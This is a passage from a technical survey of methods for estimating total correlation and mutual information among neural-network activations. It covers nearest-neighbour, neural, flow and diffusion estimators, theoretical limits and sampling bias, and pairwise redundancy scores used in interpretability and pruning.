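The method that needs the least computation puts the measured correlation matrix C into the Gaussian formula, T = −½ ln det C. On raw activations, this can fail even when the dependence is simple. Suppose two neurons output $e^{2z_1}$ and $e^{2z_2}$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are standard Gaussians with a correlation of 0.8. Each output is a strictly increasing function of its Gaussian, so T is 0.511 nats, the same as for $z_1$ and $z_2$. But the outputs have a correlation of only 0.44, so the formula gives 0.11 nats.

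Converting each neuron's activations to Gaussian values using their ranks, as in the first half of an RBIG round, removes any distortion of this kind. Apart from sampling error, the formula is then exact for data with a Gaussian copula and too low for other data. The conversion doesn't help when the neurons are dependent but every correlation is zero. For the earlier group of three neurons, where the number of negative values is always even, the estimate is still 0 instead of 0.69 nats.

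The formula also becomes unstable when neurons are nearly copies of each other. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* that a small error Δr in a correlation r changes the mutual information of a Gaussian pair by about rΔr/(1 − r²). At r = 0.999, an error of 0.0001 changes the result by 0.05 nats. If a computer stores correlations to about six decimal places, as in single precision, the largest finite value it can compute is about 6.6 nats per pair.

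### Distances between rows

Nearest-neighbour estimators don't assume a shape for the distribution. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger proposed the standard version, known as KSG, in 2004. For each row of the table, the program finds the distance ε to the k-th nearest other row, where the distance between two rows is their largest difference in any one neuron. It then takes each neuron j separately and counts the rows $m_j$ whose activation lies within ε of the current row's activation. With n neurons and N rows, the estimate is

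$$\hat T = \psi(k) + (n-1)\,\psi(N) - \Big\langle \sum_{j=1}^n \psi(m_j+1)\Big\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets denote the average over rows and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers.

With two neurons, 10,000 rows and k = 1, the nearest row typically lies about 0.005 of the range away if the neurons are independent and evenly distributed, and roughly a hundred rows fall within that distance on each neuron alone. If the neurons are near copies, the nearest row is much closer and only one or two rows fall within that distance on each neuron, which makes the estimate large.

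This works as long as the density is roughly constant within each neighbourhood. The assumption fails when dependence is strong, because the data lie on a thin ridge, and when there are many neurons, because the neighbourhoods become too wide. Even for exact copies, the counts can't fall below k − 1, so with k = 1 the estimate for a pair can't exceed about ln N + 0.58 nats. Raising this limit by one nat takes about 2.7 times as many rows.

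The direction of the error is hard to predict. *NMINE* (2026) compares a KSG-based estimate of normalized mutual information (mutual information rescaled by the entropies) with a neural one in tests with one to eight dimensions. As the dimension grew, the KSG-based estimate exceeded the true value by more and more, while the neural estimate was too low.

### Similarity matrices

Yu, Alesiani and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Dependence with Matrix-based Entropy Functional*, avoid densities altogether. For each neuron, they build an N-by-N matrix whose entries give the similarity between its activations on every two inputs, and scale the matrix so that its eigenvalues λ add up to 1. They then treat the eigenvalues as probabilities and calculate the Rényi entropy, a generalization of Shannon's:

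$$S_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log_2\sum_{i=1}^N \lambda_i^\alpha$$

If a neuron gives the same activation on every input, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the entropy is zero. If no two activations are at all similar, every eigenvalue is 1/N and the entropy is log₂ N bits. For the joint entropy, Yu and colleagues multiply the neurons' matrices entry by entry, so two inputs count as similar only if they are similar for every neuron. They subtract the joint entropy from the sum of the neurons' separate entropies to get a version of T, then divide it by its largest possible value to get a number between 0 and 1.

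They used this measure mainly to detect dependence. In one test, they multiplied each of five Gaussian variables by independent Gaussian noise, which makes the products dependent on the originals but uncorrelated with them. Their measure detected this dependence more reliably than several established measures over a wide range of α.

The matrix-based measure of Yu and colleagues is less suitable for measuring how strongly the neurons in a large group depend on one another. Yu and colleagues state that it is zero exactly when the variables are independent, but this can't hold for large groups in a finite sample. With N rows of data, the joint entropy is at most log₂ N bits, or 13.3 bits for 10,000 rows, however many neurons there are. Suppose a hundred independent neurons each have a matrix entropy of 2 bits. Their entropies sum to 200 bits, so the normalized measure is at least 186.7/198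 = 0.94, almost the maximum. The values also depend on α and on the width of the similarity function, and the number of operations grows with the cube of N. Yu and colleagues suggest averaging over small random subsamples to reduce the computation, but this further lowers the maximum joint entropy.

### Hidden factors

Ver Steeg and Galstyan's correlation explanation, or CorEx, looks for a hidden variable that accounts for the dependence. For any variable Y,

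$$T(X) = \sum_{i=1}^n I(X_i;Y) - I(X;Y) + T(X\mid Y),$$

where X stands for the whole group and T(X | Y) is the average total correlation that remains once Y is known. This remainder is never negative, so the first two terms give a lower bound on T. CorEx searches for the Y that makes the bound as large as possible.

The bound is exact when the neurons are independent given Y. In the earlier example of a hundred on/off neurons that respond differently to prose and code, let Y be the kind of text. Each neuron shares 0.53 bits with Y, for a total of 53 bits, and the whole group shares about 1 bit with Y. The difference is 52 bits, which equals T.

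CorEx needs a factor with few values because it has to estimate how each neuron behaves under each value. It alternates between assigning rows to the factor's values and re-estimating the neurons' behaviour from those assignments. Each estimate involves only one neuron and the factor, so the method can handle large groups. But a factor with few values can miss synergy. For three neurons with fixed parity, a two-valued factor that separates the state 000 from the others explains only 0.12 of the 1 bit of dependence. To explain the whole bit, the factor needs a separate value for each of the four possible states.

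The lower bound holds for the true probabilities. With finite data, the search can find factors that fit only the sample, and the estimate can then exceed T unless the researcher calculates it on new rows.

### Neural networks and the chain rule

Several neural estimators measure the mutual information between two variables by training a network, called a critic, to distinguish real pairs from re-paired ones. A re-paired example combines the x of one row with the y of another, which breaks the dependence between them. In Mutual Information Neural Estimation (MINE), the critic assigns a score f(x, y) to each pair, and training makes the right-hand side of

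$$I(X;Y) \ge E_{\text{real}}[f(x,y)] - \ln E_{\text{re-paired}}\big[e^{f(x,y)}\big]$$

as large as possible. With a perfect critic, the two sides are equal.

The average of $e^f$ is hard to estimate from a sample when the mutual information is high. At 20 nats, the best critic gives real pairs a score of about 20, and re-paired examples that score this highly may have a probability of only about $e^{-20}$, or one in 500 million. These examples contribute substantially to the average, but an ordinary sample contains none of them. Hu and Príncipe also suspect that re-pairing contributes to MINE's instability, since N real pairs produce N² possible combinations. They avoid re-pairing by training one network on x and another on y.

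*Estimating Total Correlation with Mutual Information Bounds* (Cheng, Hao and Carin, 2020) extends such estimators to T. One version follows the chain rule and adds one neuron at a time, estimating its mutual information with all the neurons before it. Another splits the group in half, estimates the mutual information between the halves, and then repeats this within each half. Both need n − 1 estimates for n neurons. Splitting T makes each quantity smaller, so a total correlation of 1,000 nats over 14,336 neurons averages about 0.07 nats per estimate. However, this would require training 14,335 critics, and their errors would add up.

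Cheng and colleagues tested this only on groups of four Gaussian variables with a T of 2 to 10 nats. They compared MINE with two other lower bounds, NWJ and InfoNCE, and with CLUB, an upper bound. The summed lower bounds stayed below the true T and the summed upper bounds stayed above it. The lower bounds did better when the group was split in half, because each critic then compares two groups of similar size. CLUB did better when one variable was split off at a time, because it has to predict one side from the other and a single variable is easier to predict.

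*Understanding the limitation of Total Correlation Estimation Based on Mutual Information Bounds* (Chen, 2023) applied the same four estimators to four-dimensional Gaussians and found that their errors and variance increased with the true T. A more likely cause than the decomposition, which Chen blames, is that the mutual information estimates get worse as the dependence grows. The decomposition follows from the chain rule, which is an exact identity.

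### Flows and denoisers

A normalizing flow is an invertible neural network that transforms data into a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian. RBIG is a flow built one layer at a time, while most flows learn all their layers together by maximizing the probability of the training data. Because the network is invertible and the factor by which it stretches volume is easy to calculate, the flow provides a density for the original activations. The average negative log density on new rows estimates the cross-entropy, which is never lower than the true joint entropy. If we subtract this average from the sum of accurate one-dimensional entropies, the estimate of T is on average too low or exact.

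Mutual information between two vectors is harder to estimate because each vector's own entropy must also be estimated in high dimensions. Foresti and colleagues explain that fitting separate models to the two vectors and to the pair gives a large bias, since the model of the pair usually implies a different distribution for each vector than that vector's own model does. An alternative is to transform each vector with its own flow and assume that the results are jointly Gaussian. When each vector is a single neuron, this is the Gaussian formula applied to ranks.

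Diffusion estimators do not assume a family of distributions. They add Gaussian noise to the data and train a network to remove it. If neurons are dependent, the noisy values of the other neurons help the network to recover each one. Bounoua, Franzese and Michiardi (2024), in *SΩI*, use this to express T as

$$T(X) = \int_0^\infty \frac{1}{4t^2}\,E\Big\|E[X\mid X_t] - \big(E[X_i\mid X_{i,t}]\big)_{i=1}^n\Big\|^2\,dt,$$

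where $X_t$ is X plus Gaussian noise of variance 2t. The first term inside the norm is the best reconstruction from all the noisy neurons together, and the second reconstructs each neuron from its own noisy value alone. If the neurons are independent, the two reconstructions are the same and T is zero.

The integral adds up the rate at which noise destroys the dependence. For two Gaussian neurons with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, adding noise of variance 1 to both lowers the correlation to 0.4 and T from 0.511 to 0.087 nats. Noise of variance below 1 therefore accounts for 83% of the integral. When the neurons are near copies of each other, almost all of the integral comes from tiny amounts of noise. Foresti and colleagues note that diffusion estimators in practice start from a small positive noise level, so they miss the dependence that less noise would destroy. The estimators could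 start lower, but the network would then need more data.

The dual total correlation can be estimated by comparing the reconstruction from all the noisy neurons with one that uses each neuron's noisy value and the exact values of the others. Bounoua and colleagues train one network for all three reconstructions, then subtract the dual total correlation from the total correlation to estimate the O-information. They tested this on ten variables, each a vector with up to 20 dimensions, using 100,000 training samples. The diffusion estimates stayed close to the true O-information. Estimators built from 18 mutual information terms were fairly accurate on redundant systems with low-dimensional variables, but they got worse as the dimension increased and did poorly on synergistic systems.

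Bounoua and colleagues also applied the method to recordings from the visual cortex of mice, treating each brain area as one variable. The O-information was higher when the animals saw a new image than when the same image reappeared, whether the analysis included three areas or six. This agrees with an earlier analysis that used partial information decomposition, but nobody knows the true values for these recordings.

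### The 2026 benchmark

The newest broad comparison, a benchmark by Foresti and colleagues, tests estimates of the mutual information between two vectors, so it applies to the individual terms of the chain rule but not directly to T. They concluded that no type of estimator was best everywhere.

Nearest-neighbour methods were generally more accurate than critics and needed much less computation for vectors of one to three dimensions with a mutual information of up to 10 nats. The critics' average errors were still 1.07 to 1.67 nats with 10,000 samples of one-dimensional variables.

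Diffusion estimators did best in higher dimensions. Foresti and colleagues gave the estimators 100,000 samples of two 64-dimensional vectors that shared 128 nats of mutual information. Their better diffusion estimator, MINDE-C, recovered about 100 nats for correlated Gaussian variables but only 50 for correlated uniform ones. The uniform variables were the same Gaussian variables after a strictly increasing transformation of each coordinate, which leaves mutual information unchanged. The estimator recovered half as much because the individual distributions were harder to learn. For neurons, we can avoid this particular problem by using ranks to convert each column to Gaussian values.

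They also built tests from real images by choosing pairs with a known dependence, such as images from the same class or with related brightness. The table gives the range of errors in nats:

| Test | True value | KSG | MINE | MINDE-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph features, 16 dimensions | 0 to 2.3 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.07–0.23 |
| Photograph features, 512 dimensions | 0 to 2.3 | too slow | 0.00–0.05 | unstable |
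| Handwritten digits, same class | 0 to 2.3 | too slow | 0.00–0.40 | 0.06–0.51 |
| Handwritten digits, related brightness | 0 to 5 | too slow | 0.00–2.30 | 0.02–1.38 |

The photograph features came from a trained network that had already separated the classes, so the dependence was easy to find. On the raw photographs, the critics failed completely. Compressing activations first could similarly help estimate how much information two layers share, but it doesn't help estimate T among individual neurons, because mixing neurons changes T.

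### Dependence from sampling noise

The chance correlations that affect RBIG's PCA rotations also inflate the Gaussian formula. For independent neurons, each squared correlation averages 1/(N − 1), whatever the neurons' distributions, and adds about half its value to the estimate. Over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs, the bias is about

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{4N}\ \text{ nats}.$$

With 100,000 rows, the bias is 42 nats for 4,096 neurons. For the 14,336 neurons in one MLP layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the same number of rows gives a bias of about 514 nats by this approximation and 540 by an exact calculation for Gaussian data. The true T was only 70 nats in the earlier example, where every pair of neurons in such a layer had a correlation of 0.01. Reducing the bias to 1 nat would take about 4 million rows for 4,096 neurons and 51 million for 14,336. If there are no more rows than neurons, the determinant is zero and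 the estimate is infinite.

If the data are Gaussian, the bias depends only on the numbers of neurons and rows, not on the true correlations, so we can calculate and subtract it. The random variation is much smaller than the bias, with a standard deviation of about 0.02 nats for 4,096 independent neurons and 100,000 rows. For other distributions, the bias can vary with the true dependence, so a correction based on independent neurons may be wrong.

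### Limits on guaranteed estimates

*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves that no method can certify a large mutual information from a modest sample without assuming something about the distribution. Suppose a method takes N pairs of observations and returns a number that, for every possible distribution, is no higher than the true mutual information at least 99% of the time. Then for any distribution and at least 50 pairs, the number is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with a probability of at least 96%. With a million pairs, this limit is 32.6 nats, even if the true value is 1,000 nats.

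The reason is easiest to see in their related theorem on the KL divergence D(p‖q). Suppose we know p exactly but have only N samples from q. Now imagine that the samples come instead from a mixture that uses q most of the time and p with probability 1/N:

$$\tilde q = \Big(1-\frac1N\Big)q + \frac1N\,p$$

The mixture's probability for any outcome is at least 1/N times that of p, so D(p‖q̃) is at most ln N. With probability at least one quarter, and about 37% for large N, none of the N samples comes from p, and the sample looks exactly like one from q. A method that rarely exceeds the true divergence therefore can't return more than ln N, however large D(p‖q) is. For a million samples, the limit is 13.8 nats.

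McAllester and Stratos use the fact that the mutual information between two discrete variables can't exceed the entropy of either one. For a sample of size N, they take a distribution with a huge number of possible outcomes and replace the rare ones with a smaller set of equally likely outcomes, whose size is a multiple of N². Under either distribution, the sample would rarely contain the same rare outcome twice, so it gives almost no evidence of which distribution produced it. But the entropy of the replacement is at most 2 ln N plus a constant. Fine binning extends the argument to continuous variables.

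The 33-nat limit applies to the mutual information between two variables or groups, and so to each term of the chain rule separately. It does not limit the T of a large group to 33 nats. For example, a hundred neurons that all copy one fair bit have a T of 99 bits, or 69 nats. If all hundred agree in each of a million rows, disagreement must be very rare, which is strong evidence that T is close to 69 nats, whatever the distribution.

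Assumptions about the distribution avoid the limit by ruling out the alternatives used in the proof. If we assume that the data are Gaussian, for example, we no longer have to consider a mixture with a rare hidden component. McAllester and Stratos make a weaker assumption, that a chosen kind of model can describe the data well. They write the mutual information as the entropy of X minus the entropy of X given Y, and fit a model to estimate each entropy. Both estimates tend to be too high, so their difference can be too high or too low and isn't a bound on the mutual information.

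In practice, it was much more accurate in their tests on two 128-dimensional Gaussian vectors. The values are in nats:

| True value | MINE | InfoNCE | Difference of entropies, Gaussian models | Difference of entropies, logistic models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.57 | 2.73 | 4.19 | 4.13 |
| 18.41 | 9.38 | 4.82 | 18.38 | 18.42 |
| 106.29 | 34.56 | 4.85 | 104.18 | 104.16 |

McAllester and Stratos trained each estimator on 3,000 batches of 128 samples and used the true values to tune its settings, which nobody could do with real activations. InfoNCE can't exceed the logarithm of its batch size, here 4.85 nats. The Gaussian models had the correct form for these data, and the logistic distribution is also bell-shaped, so the test shows how well such models can work under a suitable assumption but not under a bad one.

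### Checking an estimate

Shuffling each column of the activation table separately keeps every neuron's own distribution but removes the dependence between neurons, so the estimate should fall to about zero. McAllester and Stratos did the equivalent with pairs of texts. Their method estimated 120 bits of mutual information between related news articles and 55 bits between sentences and their translations. After shuffling, the estimates were −2.4 and −2.6 bits. Repeating the shuffle also shows how much the estimate varies by chance. Yu and colleagues shuffled their data 100 times and counted a dependence as real only if its estimate exceeded a high percentile of the estimates from the shuffled data.

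An estimator that always returns zero would pass this test. WKL, a nearest-neighbour method in the benchmark by Foresti and colleagues, returned almost exactly zero on the 16-dimensional photograph features. Its error equalled the true value at every level tested, up to 2.3 nats.

Testing the estimator on data with a known T detects this failure. To build such data, one draws N rows from a Gaussian distribution with a chosen correlation matrix C, then reorders each column of activations to match the rank order of the corresponding Gaussian column. Each neuron keeps the same activations, but the neurons' joint distribution now has a T of −½ ln det C, provided that no activations are tied. Tied values, such as the zeros of a ReLU neuron, lower T.

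This test favours the Gaussian formula on ranks, so it also needs to include other kinds of dependence. Groups of three neurons that always have an even number of negative values add 0.69 nats each and have no pairwise correlations. A neuron that is the sum of a hundred others plus 1% independent noise tests whether the estimator can find 2.30 nats spread over many weak correlations. An estimator that misses a planted dependence can't show that the same kind is absent from the real activations.

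Calculating the estimate on different numbers of rows can reveal a bias. The table gives the average result of the Gaussian formula for 4,096 independent Gaussian neurons:

| Rows | Estimated T (nats) |
|---|---|
| 25,000 | 177.7 |
| 50,000 | 86.3 |
| 100,000 | 42.5 |
| 200,000 | 21.1 |

The estimate roughly halves each time the number of rows doubles. If the error is proportional to 1/N, doubling the estimate from 2N rows and subtracting the estimate from N rows cancels the error. Applied to the last two lines, this gives 2 × 21.1 − 42.5 = −0.3 nats, close to the true value of zero.

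If an estimate keeps rising as rows are added, the method may be treating every activation as unique. In that case, each doubling of the rows adds (n − 1) ln 2 nats for n neurons, or 2,838 nats for 4,096 neurons. An estimate that levels off can also be wrong. In the benchmark by Foresti and colleagues, the largest InfoNCE critic had an average error of 1.29 nats with 1,000 samples and 1.07 nats with both 5,000 and 10,000.

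## Pairwise scores used in interpretability

Estimating the total correlation of a whole layer takes more data than most interpretability projects collect, so researchers usually compare neurons in pairs. Most of their methods score each pair separately, but one recent method fits a pairwise model to all the pairs together.

### Best matches and clusters

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) asked whether networks that start from different random weights learn the same neurons. They trained four networks of the same design to classify photographs, and each reached about 59% accuracy. They calculated the Pearson correlation between every neuron in one network and every neuron in the same layer of another. In these layers, a "neuron" is a filter that the network applies at every position in the image, and each position gives a separate row of the activation table. The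 first layer has 96 filters, so comparing this layer across two networks gives 9,216 correlations.

Li and colleagues used these correlations to match neurons in two ways. The first matches each neuron to its most highly correlated counterpart, even if several neurons share it. The second pairs neurons one to one to maximize the sum of the correlations. In the first layer, the best-match correlations ranged from nearly 1 to about 0.3. The two methods agreed for most neurons, but where they differed, the one-to-one match often had a much lower correlation. This could happen if one network used six neurons to represent faces and the other used five. The sixth neuron would then have no counterpart of its own, although the other network might represent the same information.

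A low best match therefore doesn't show that information is missing. Suppose one network has a hundred independent neurons of equal variance. A second network also has a hundred neurons, and each one sums all the neurons in the first, using weights of equal size with signs chosen so that the sums are uncorrelated. The correlation between any neuron in one network and any neuron in the other is then 0.1 or −0.1, but each network's activations determine the other's exactly. Li and colleagues looked for relations of this kind by predicting each neuron from a few neurons in the other network. They concluded that different networks learn some of the same low-dimensional subspaces but use different neurons to span them.

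Li and colleagues also repeated the matching with mutual information to check whether correlation had missed dependence between individual neurons. Seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same, and they concluded that correlation was adequate. This supports correlation as a measure of similarity between two neurons, but it doesn't test dependence within groups, because they calculated mutual information in pairs too. The best pairs are also an easy test, because two neurons with a correlation near 1 have high mutual information anyway. A dependent pair that correlation misses, such as X and X², would be among the poorly correlated ones. They say the results for the worst matches were similar, but they give a count only for the best.

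Gurnee and colleagues used correlations to match neurons across language models in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* clusters neurons within a single network by the absolute value of their correlation. Ignoring the sign makes sense if an engineer can adjust the next layer's weights to compensate.

Clustering groups neurons by their pairwise scores, but the groups can be misleading. If neuron A has a correlation of 0.9 with B, and B has the same correlation with C, then A and C must have a correlation of at least 0.62. If both correlations are 0.7 instead, A and C can be uncorrelated. A method that joins neurons through chains of similar pairs can therefore put uncorrelated neurons in one cluster. It can also leave out a neuron whose activity is almost perfectly predictable from the rest of the layer, if no single neuron correlates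 strongly with it.

### A Gaussian score for pruning

Cherilyn and Safaai use a pair score to help decide which neurons to prune from a language model. They don't correlate the activations themselves. For each token, they multiply a neuron's activation by the gradient of the model's prediction error, which measures how much a small increase in the activation would change that error. The product estimates the neuron's contribution to the error. If two neurons' contributions have a correlation of r, their redundancy score is

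$$\mathrm{Red} = -\tfrac12\ln\big(1-\max(r,0)^2\big).$$

For positive r, this score is the mutual information of a Gaussian pair. It is 0.005 nats at r = 0.1, 0.14 at r = 0.5 and 0.83 at r = 0.9. Cherilyn and Safaai don't assume that the contributions are Gaussian and use the score only as a way to rank neurons that takes little compute. They set it to zero for negative correlations because they don't consider neurons with opposing contributions substitutes. This fits their pruning method, which deletes neurons without adjusting the remaining weights.

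The score compares ordinary neurons with "supernodes", the 1% of neurons in each layer that matter most to the prediction error. For each candidate neuron, Cherilyn and Safaai average its scores with the five supernodes it resembles most. They rank the candidates by this average and multiply the estimated importance of each by a factor that falls from 1 for the least redundant to 0.2 for the most redundant. The factor falls steeply only near the end of the ranking. It is 0.997 for the middle candidate and about 0.66 for one more redundant than 90% of the others.

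In the main test on Llama-3.1-8B, the redundancy score made little difference. Removing half of the MLP neurons gave a perplexity of 54.8 with the score and 55.8 without it. Doubling the amount of text used to calculate the scores lowered a similar variant's perplexity from 55.7 to 48.4, so a difference of 1 could easily come from the choice of text.

Averaging pair scores can also put neurons in the wrong order, ranking a less predictable neuron as more redundant. Suppose five independent supernodes each have a correlation of 0.44 with one candidate. Together they explain 97% of its variance, but its average score is 0.11 nats. A second candidate has a correlation of 0.9 with one supernode and zero with the others. The supernodes explain 81% of its variance, but its average score is higher, at 0.17 nats.

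### Mutual information between subspaces

Pair scores can also compare groups of coordinates. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) study the vector that a language model's layers read from and add to. They look for a rotation that divides this vector into subspaces that are as independent as possible. Ideally, each subspace holds one kind of information, such as the identity of the previous token.

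Their training method adjusts the rotation so that, within each subspace, every data point is close to its nearest neighbour. This is related to total correlation because entropy can be estimated from nearest-neighbour distances, with closer neighbours meaning lower entropy. A rotation leaves the joint entropy unchanged, so lowering the entropies of the separate subspaces lowers the T between them. The link is only approximate because the entropy estimate uses the logarithm of the distance and the training method uses the distance itself. Huang and Hahn tried adding the logarithm but found it didn't help.

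To determine how large each subspace should be, the method starts with small subspaces of equal size and regularly estimates the mutual information between each pair with the KSG nearest-neighbour estimator. It divides each estimate by the two subspaces' combined number of dimensions, a rough stand-in for the largest value the mutual information could take. If the result is above a threshold, it merges them.

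In an artificial example with 40 features in two separate groups, the method found two six-dimensional subspaces, one for each group. Huang and Hahn also tested it on GPT-2 Small, a language model. Earlier researchers had worked out how it performs certain tasks. Huang and Hahn replaced the contents of one subspace at a time and measured how concentrated the effect of changing one piece of information was in a few subspaces. On a scale where 0 means evenly spread, the average was 0.71 for their method, 0.56 for the best alternative and 0.21 for a random rotation.

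Training reduces, at least approximately, the dependence among all the subspaces, but the method uses only pairwise scores to decide which ones to merge. Three subspaces that obeyed a parity rule would share no information in pairs, so the method would never merge them. The estimates also become less reliable as the subspaces grow, because nearest-neighbour methods work best in a few dimensions. Since rotation changes T, independence between these subspaces does not determine how dependent the original neurons are.

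### Sparse autoencoder features

Many interpretability researchers study features instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to reconstruct activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature has an activation on each input and a fixed decoder vector, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Researchers can compare two features by how often they are active together or by the angle between their decoder vectors.

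*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) uses both kinds of comparison on SAEs trained on vision models. Its co-activation matrix is ZᵀZ, where Z is the table of feature activations with one row per input. Each entry sums the products of two features' activations over all inputs. Unlike a correlation, it doesn't subtract the averages, so two features that are often active have a large entry even if they are independent.

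Costa and colleagues summarize this matrix by its effective rank. To calculate it, they scale the eigenvalues to sum to 1, treat them as probabilities and take the exponential of their entropy. The effective rank is p if all p eigenvalues are equal and 1 if only one is nonzero. As they allowed more features to be active on each input, the effective rank soon levelled off in ordinary SAEs but kept growing in their own design, which chooses features one at a time to explain what the earlier ones left over. They interpret this growth as a sign that the SAE uses more varied combinations of features.

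The Babel function can be used to compare decoder vectors. For a given r, it is the largest sum of absolute similarities between one feature and a group of r others, over all choices of feature and group. It can reveal overlap that is spread over many features. For example, if a feature's direction is an equal mixture of the perpendicular directions of a hundred other features, its similarity with each is only 0.1, but the sum is 10.

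This sum can also overcount. If a feature has a similarity of 0.1 to each of a hundred identical directions, the sum is again 10, but those directions account for only 1% of the feature's squared length, compared with all of it in the first case. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to know how the hundred directions relate to one another.

Decoder similarity is also computed from the SAE's weights, not from the inputs. Two features with perpendicular decoder vectors can be active on exactly the same inputs, and two with similar vectors may never be active together. For example, Costa and colleagues found that the decoder vectors in their SAE overlapped more than those in ordinary SAEs when compared across the whole dictionary, but less when compared only among features active on the same input.

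### The pairwise Ising model

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues fit a pairwise model to SAE features to try to find out which features represent the same manifold. A manifold here is the curved arrangement that some concepts have in a language model's activations. For example, the days of the week lie roughly on a circle. An SAE tends to divide a manifold among many features, each active in a different region.

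They record only whether each feature is active ($s_i = 1$) or inactive ($s_i = -1$) and fit the Ising model described earlier. To avoid the cost of an exact fit, they maximize a simpler quantity, the probability of each feature given all the others. If $h_i$ again controls how often feature i is active and $J_{ij}$ is the coupling between features i and j, the probability that feature i is active is

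$$P(s_i = 1 \mid \text{the others}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-2h_i - 2\sum_{j\neq i} J_{ij}s_j\big)}.$$

This is a logistic regression of one feature on all the rest. Bhalla and colleagues also penalize the couplings, then group features with strong couplings, whether positive or negative.

A coupling can differ from a correlation because it takes the other features into account. Suppose A influences B, and B influences C, with a correlation of 0.8 in each case and no other connection. A and C then have a correlation of 0.64, but the coupling between them is zero, because A provides no further information about C once B is known. A coupling accounts only for features in the model, so if B is left out, A and C will appear to be directly coupled.

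Negative couplings matter here because features for different parts of a manifold tend to exclude one another. Suppose seven features represent the days of the week, and exactly one is active on each input, equally often. Any two have a correlation of −0.17 and mutual information of 0.035 bits. The mutual information of the 21 pairs adds up to 0.72 bits, while T is 1.33 bits. A pairwise model can still account for all 1.33 bits, because if no two features are ever active together and each is active a seventh of the time, exactly one must be active on every input.

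Finding such exclusions in ordinary text takes a lot of data. If only 1% of inputs mention a day, each day's feature is active on one input in 700, and the correlation between any two is about −0.001. If two such features were independent, they would be active together only about twice in a million inputs, so telling exclusion from chance would take several million inputs.

Bhalla and colleagues first tested their method on artificial data made from 48 known manifolds, and the Ising couplings formed blocks that matched the manifolds. They then compared five scores on features from an SAE trained on Llama-3.1-8B, using three features each for colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation, the probability that one feature is active given that another is, separated the three concepts most clearly. Pointwise mutual information was less clear than those two, and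 correlation and decoder similarity did not separate the concepts.

This test covers only nine features, and conditional co-activation is itself a pair score. The comparison therefore shows that the choice of score matters, but not that researchers need a joint model. When Bhalla and colleagues applied the Ising model without labels, it recovered groups of features for temperature, colours and political bias, and found a new group related to uncertainty in scientific measurements. They still describe the method as an unreliable workaround because many features respond to more than one concept.

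### Why researchers compare pairs

One reason for using pairwise scores is that they take little computation and memory. A layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons and therefore 102.8 million pairs. A single matrix multiplication gives all their correlations, which take up about 0.4 gigabytes at four bytes each. The same layer has 491 billion groups of three neurons, and one number for each would take up about 2 terabytes. Comparing neurons with a small set of supernodes takes even less computation and memory than comparing every pair. Cherilyn and Safaai's redundancy scores for the whole model took 12 minutes to compute on one graphics processor.

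For measures that use the whole correlation matrix at once, the amount of data needed is a greater problem than the amount of computation. The determinant of a matrix with 14,336 rows takes about a trillion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in seconds.

Cherilyn and Safaai used 64 passages of 512 tokens, or 32,768 rows. If the rows are independent, the correlation between two unrelated neurons has a standard error of about 0.0055. As long as the activations don't have very extreme values, the largest chance correlation among all 102.8 million pairs would usually be about 0.03, so a correlation of 0.3 would be easy to distinguish from noise. But with the same number of rows, the Gaussian formula would give a T of about 1,865 nats for a layer of independent neurons. Adding a neuron to the analysis also leaves the scores of existing pairs unchanged, although it can change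 a regression or an Ising coupling.

Pairs are also easier to interpret. Li and colleagues could plot two neurons' activations against each other and compare the image patches that most strongly activated each neuron. If two neurons are near copies, their score also shows which neuron could replace which, whereas a layer's T does not.

### Undercounting and overcounting

Two Gaussian groups show how pair scores can go wrong in opposite directions. In the first, described earlier, one neuron sums a hundred independent neurons plus enough noise that the hundred explain 99% of its variance. The second has a hundred neurons, with a correlation of 0.1 between every pair.

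| | Noisy sum | Equal correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Number of neurons | 101 | 100 |
| Largest correlation | 0.0995 | 0.1 |
| Sum of pairwise mutual informations | 0.50 nats | 24.9 nats |
| Total correlation T | 2.30 nats | 4.0 nats |
| Sum of one neuron's squared correlations | 0.99 (sum neuron) | 0.99 |
| Variance of that neuron explained by all others | 99% | 9.2% |

A threshold on the largest correlation would barely distinguish the groups. The sum of mutual information over pairs is less than a quarter of T for the noisy-sum group, but about six times T for the group with equal correlations.

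The last two rows show why no formula based only on one neuron's list of correlations can measure how predictable that neuron is from the others. The sum neuron has 100 correlations of 0.0995, and each neuron in the other group has 99 correlations of 0.1. These lists are nearly identical, but only the sum neuron is almost completely predictable, because the other neurons relate to one another differently in the two cases. The neurons that feed the noisy sum are independent, so each explains a different 0.99% of the sum neuron's variance. The neurons in the second group all carry the same weak signal, which makes up 10% of each neuron's variance, so adding more neurons could never explain more than that 10%.

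Averaging the correlations loses the same information. Suppose a hundred neurons form five blocks of 20, with a correlation of 0.521 within each block and none between blocks. The average correlation over all pairs is still 0.1, but T is 29.0 nats instead of 4.0. Cherilyn and Safaai reported a correlation ratio of 1.06 (1.21 in late layers) for neurons drawing on the previous layer's supernodes. This ratio compares averages of the same kind, so we can't use it to determine how much joint redundancy those neurons contain.

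Both the log determinant and linear regression correct these errors, because they use the correlations among all the neurons. They are closely related. If we put the neurons in any order and let $R_i^2$ be the share of neuron i's variance that the earlier neurons explain in a linear regression, then

$$T = -\tfrac12\ln\det C = -\tfrac12\sum_{i=2}^n\ln\big(1-R_i^2\big)$$

for Gaussian activations. In the noisy sum, if the sum neuron comes last, every $R_i^2$ is zero except the last, which is 0.99. In the group with equal correlations, $R_i^2$ rises from 1% for the second neuron to 9.2% for the hundredth, so each new neuron adds only a little.

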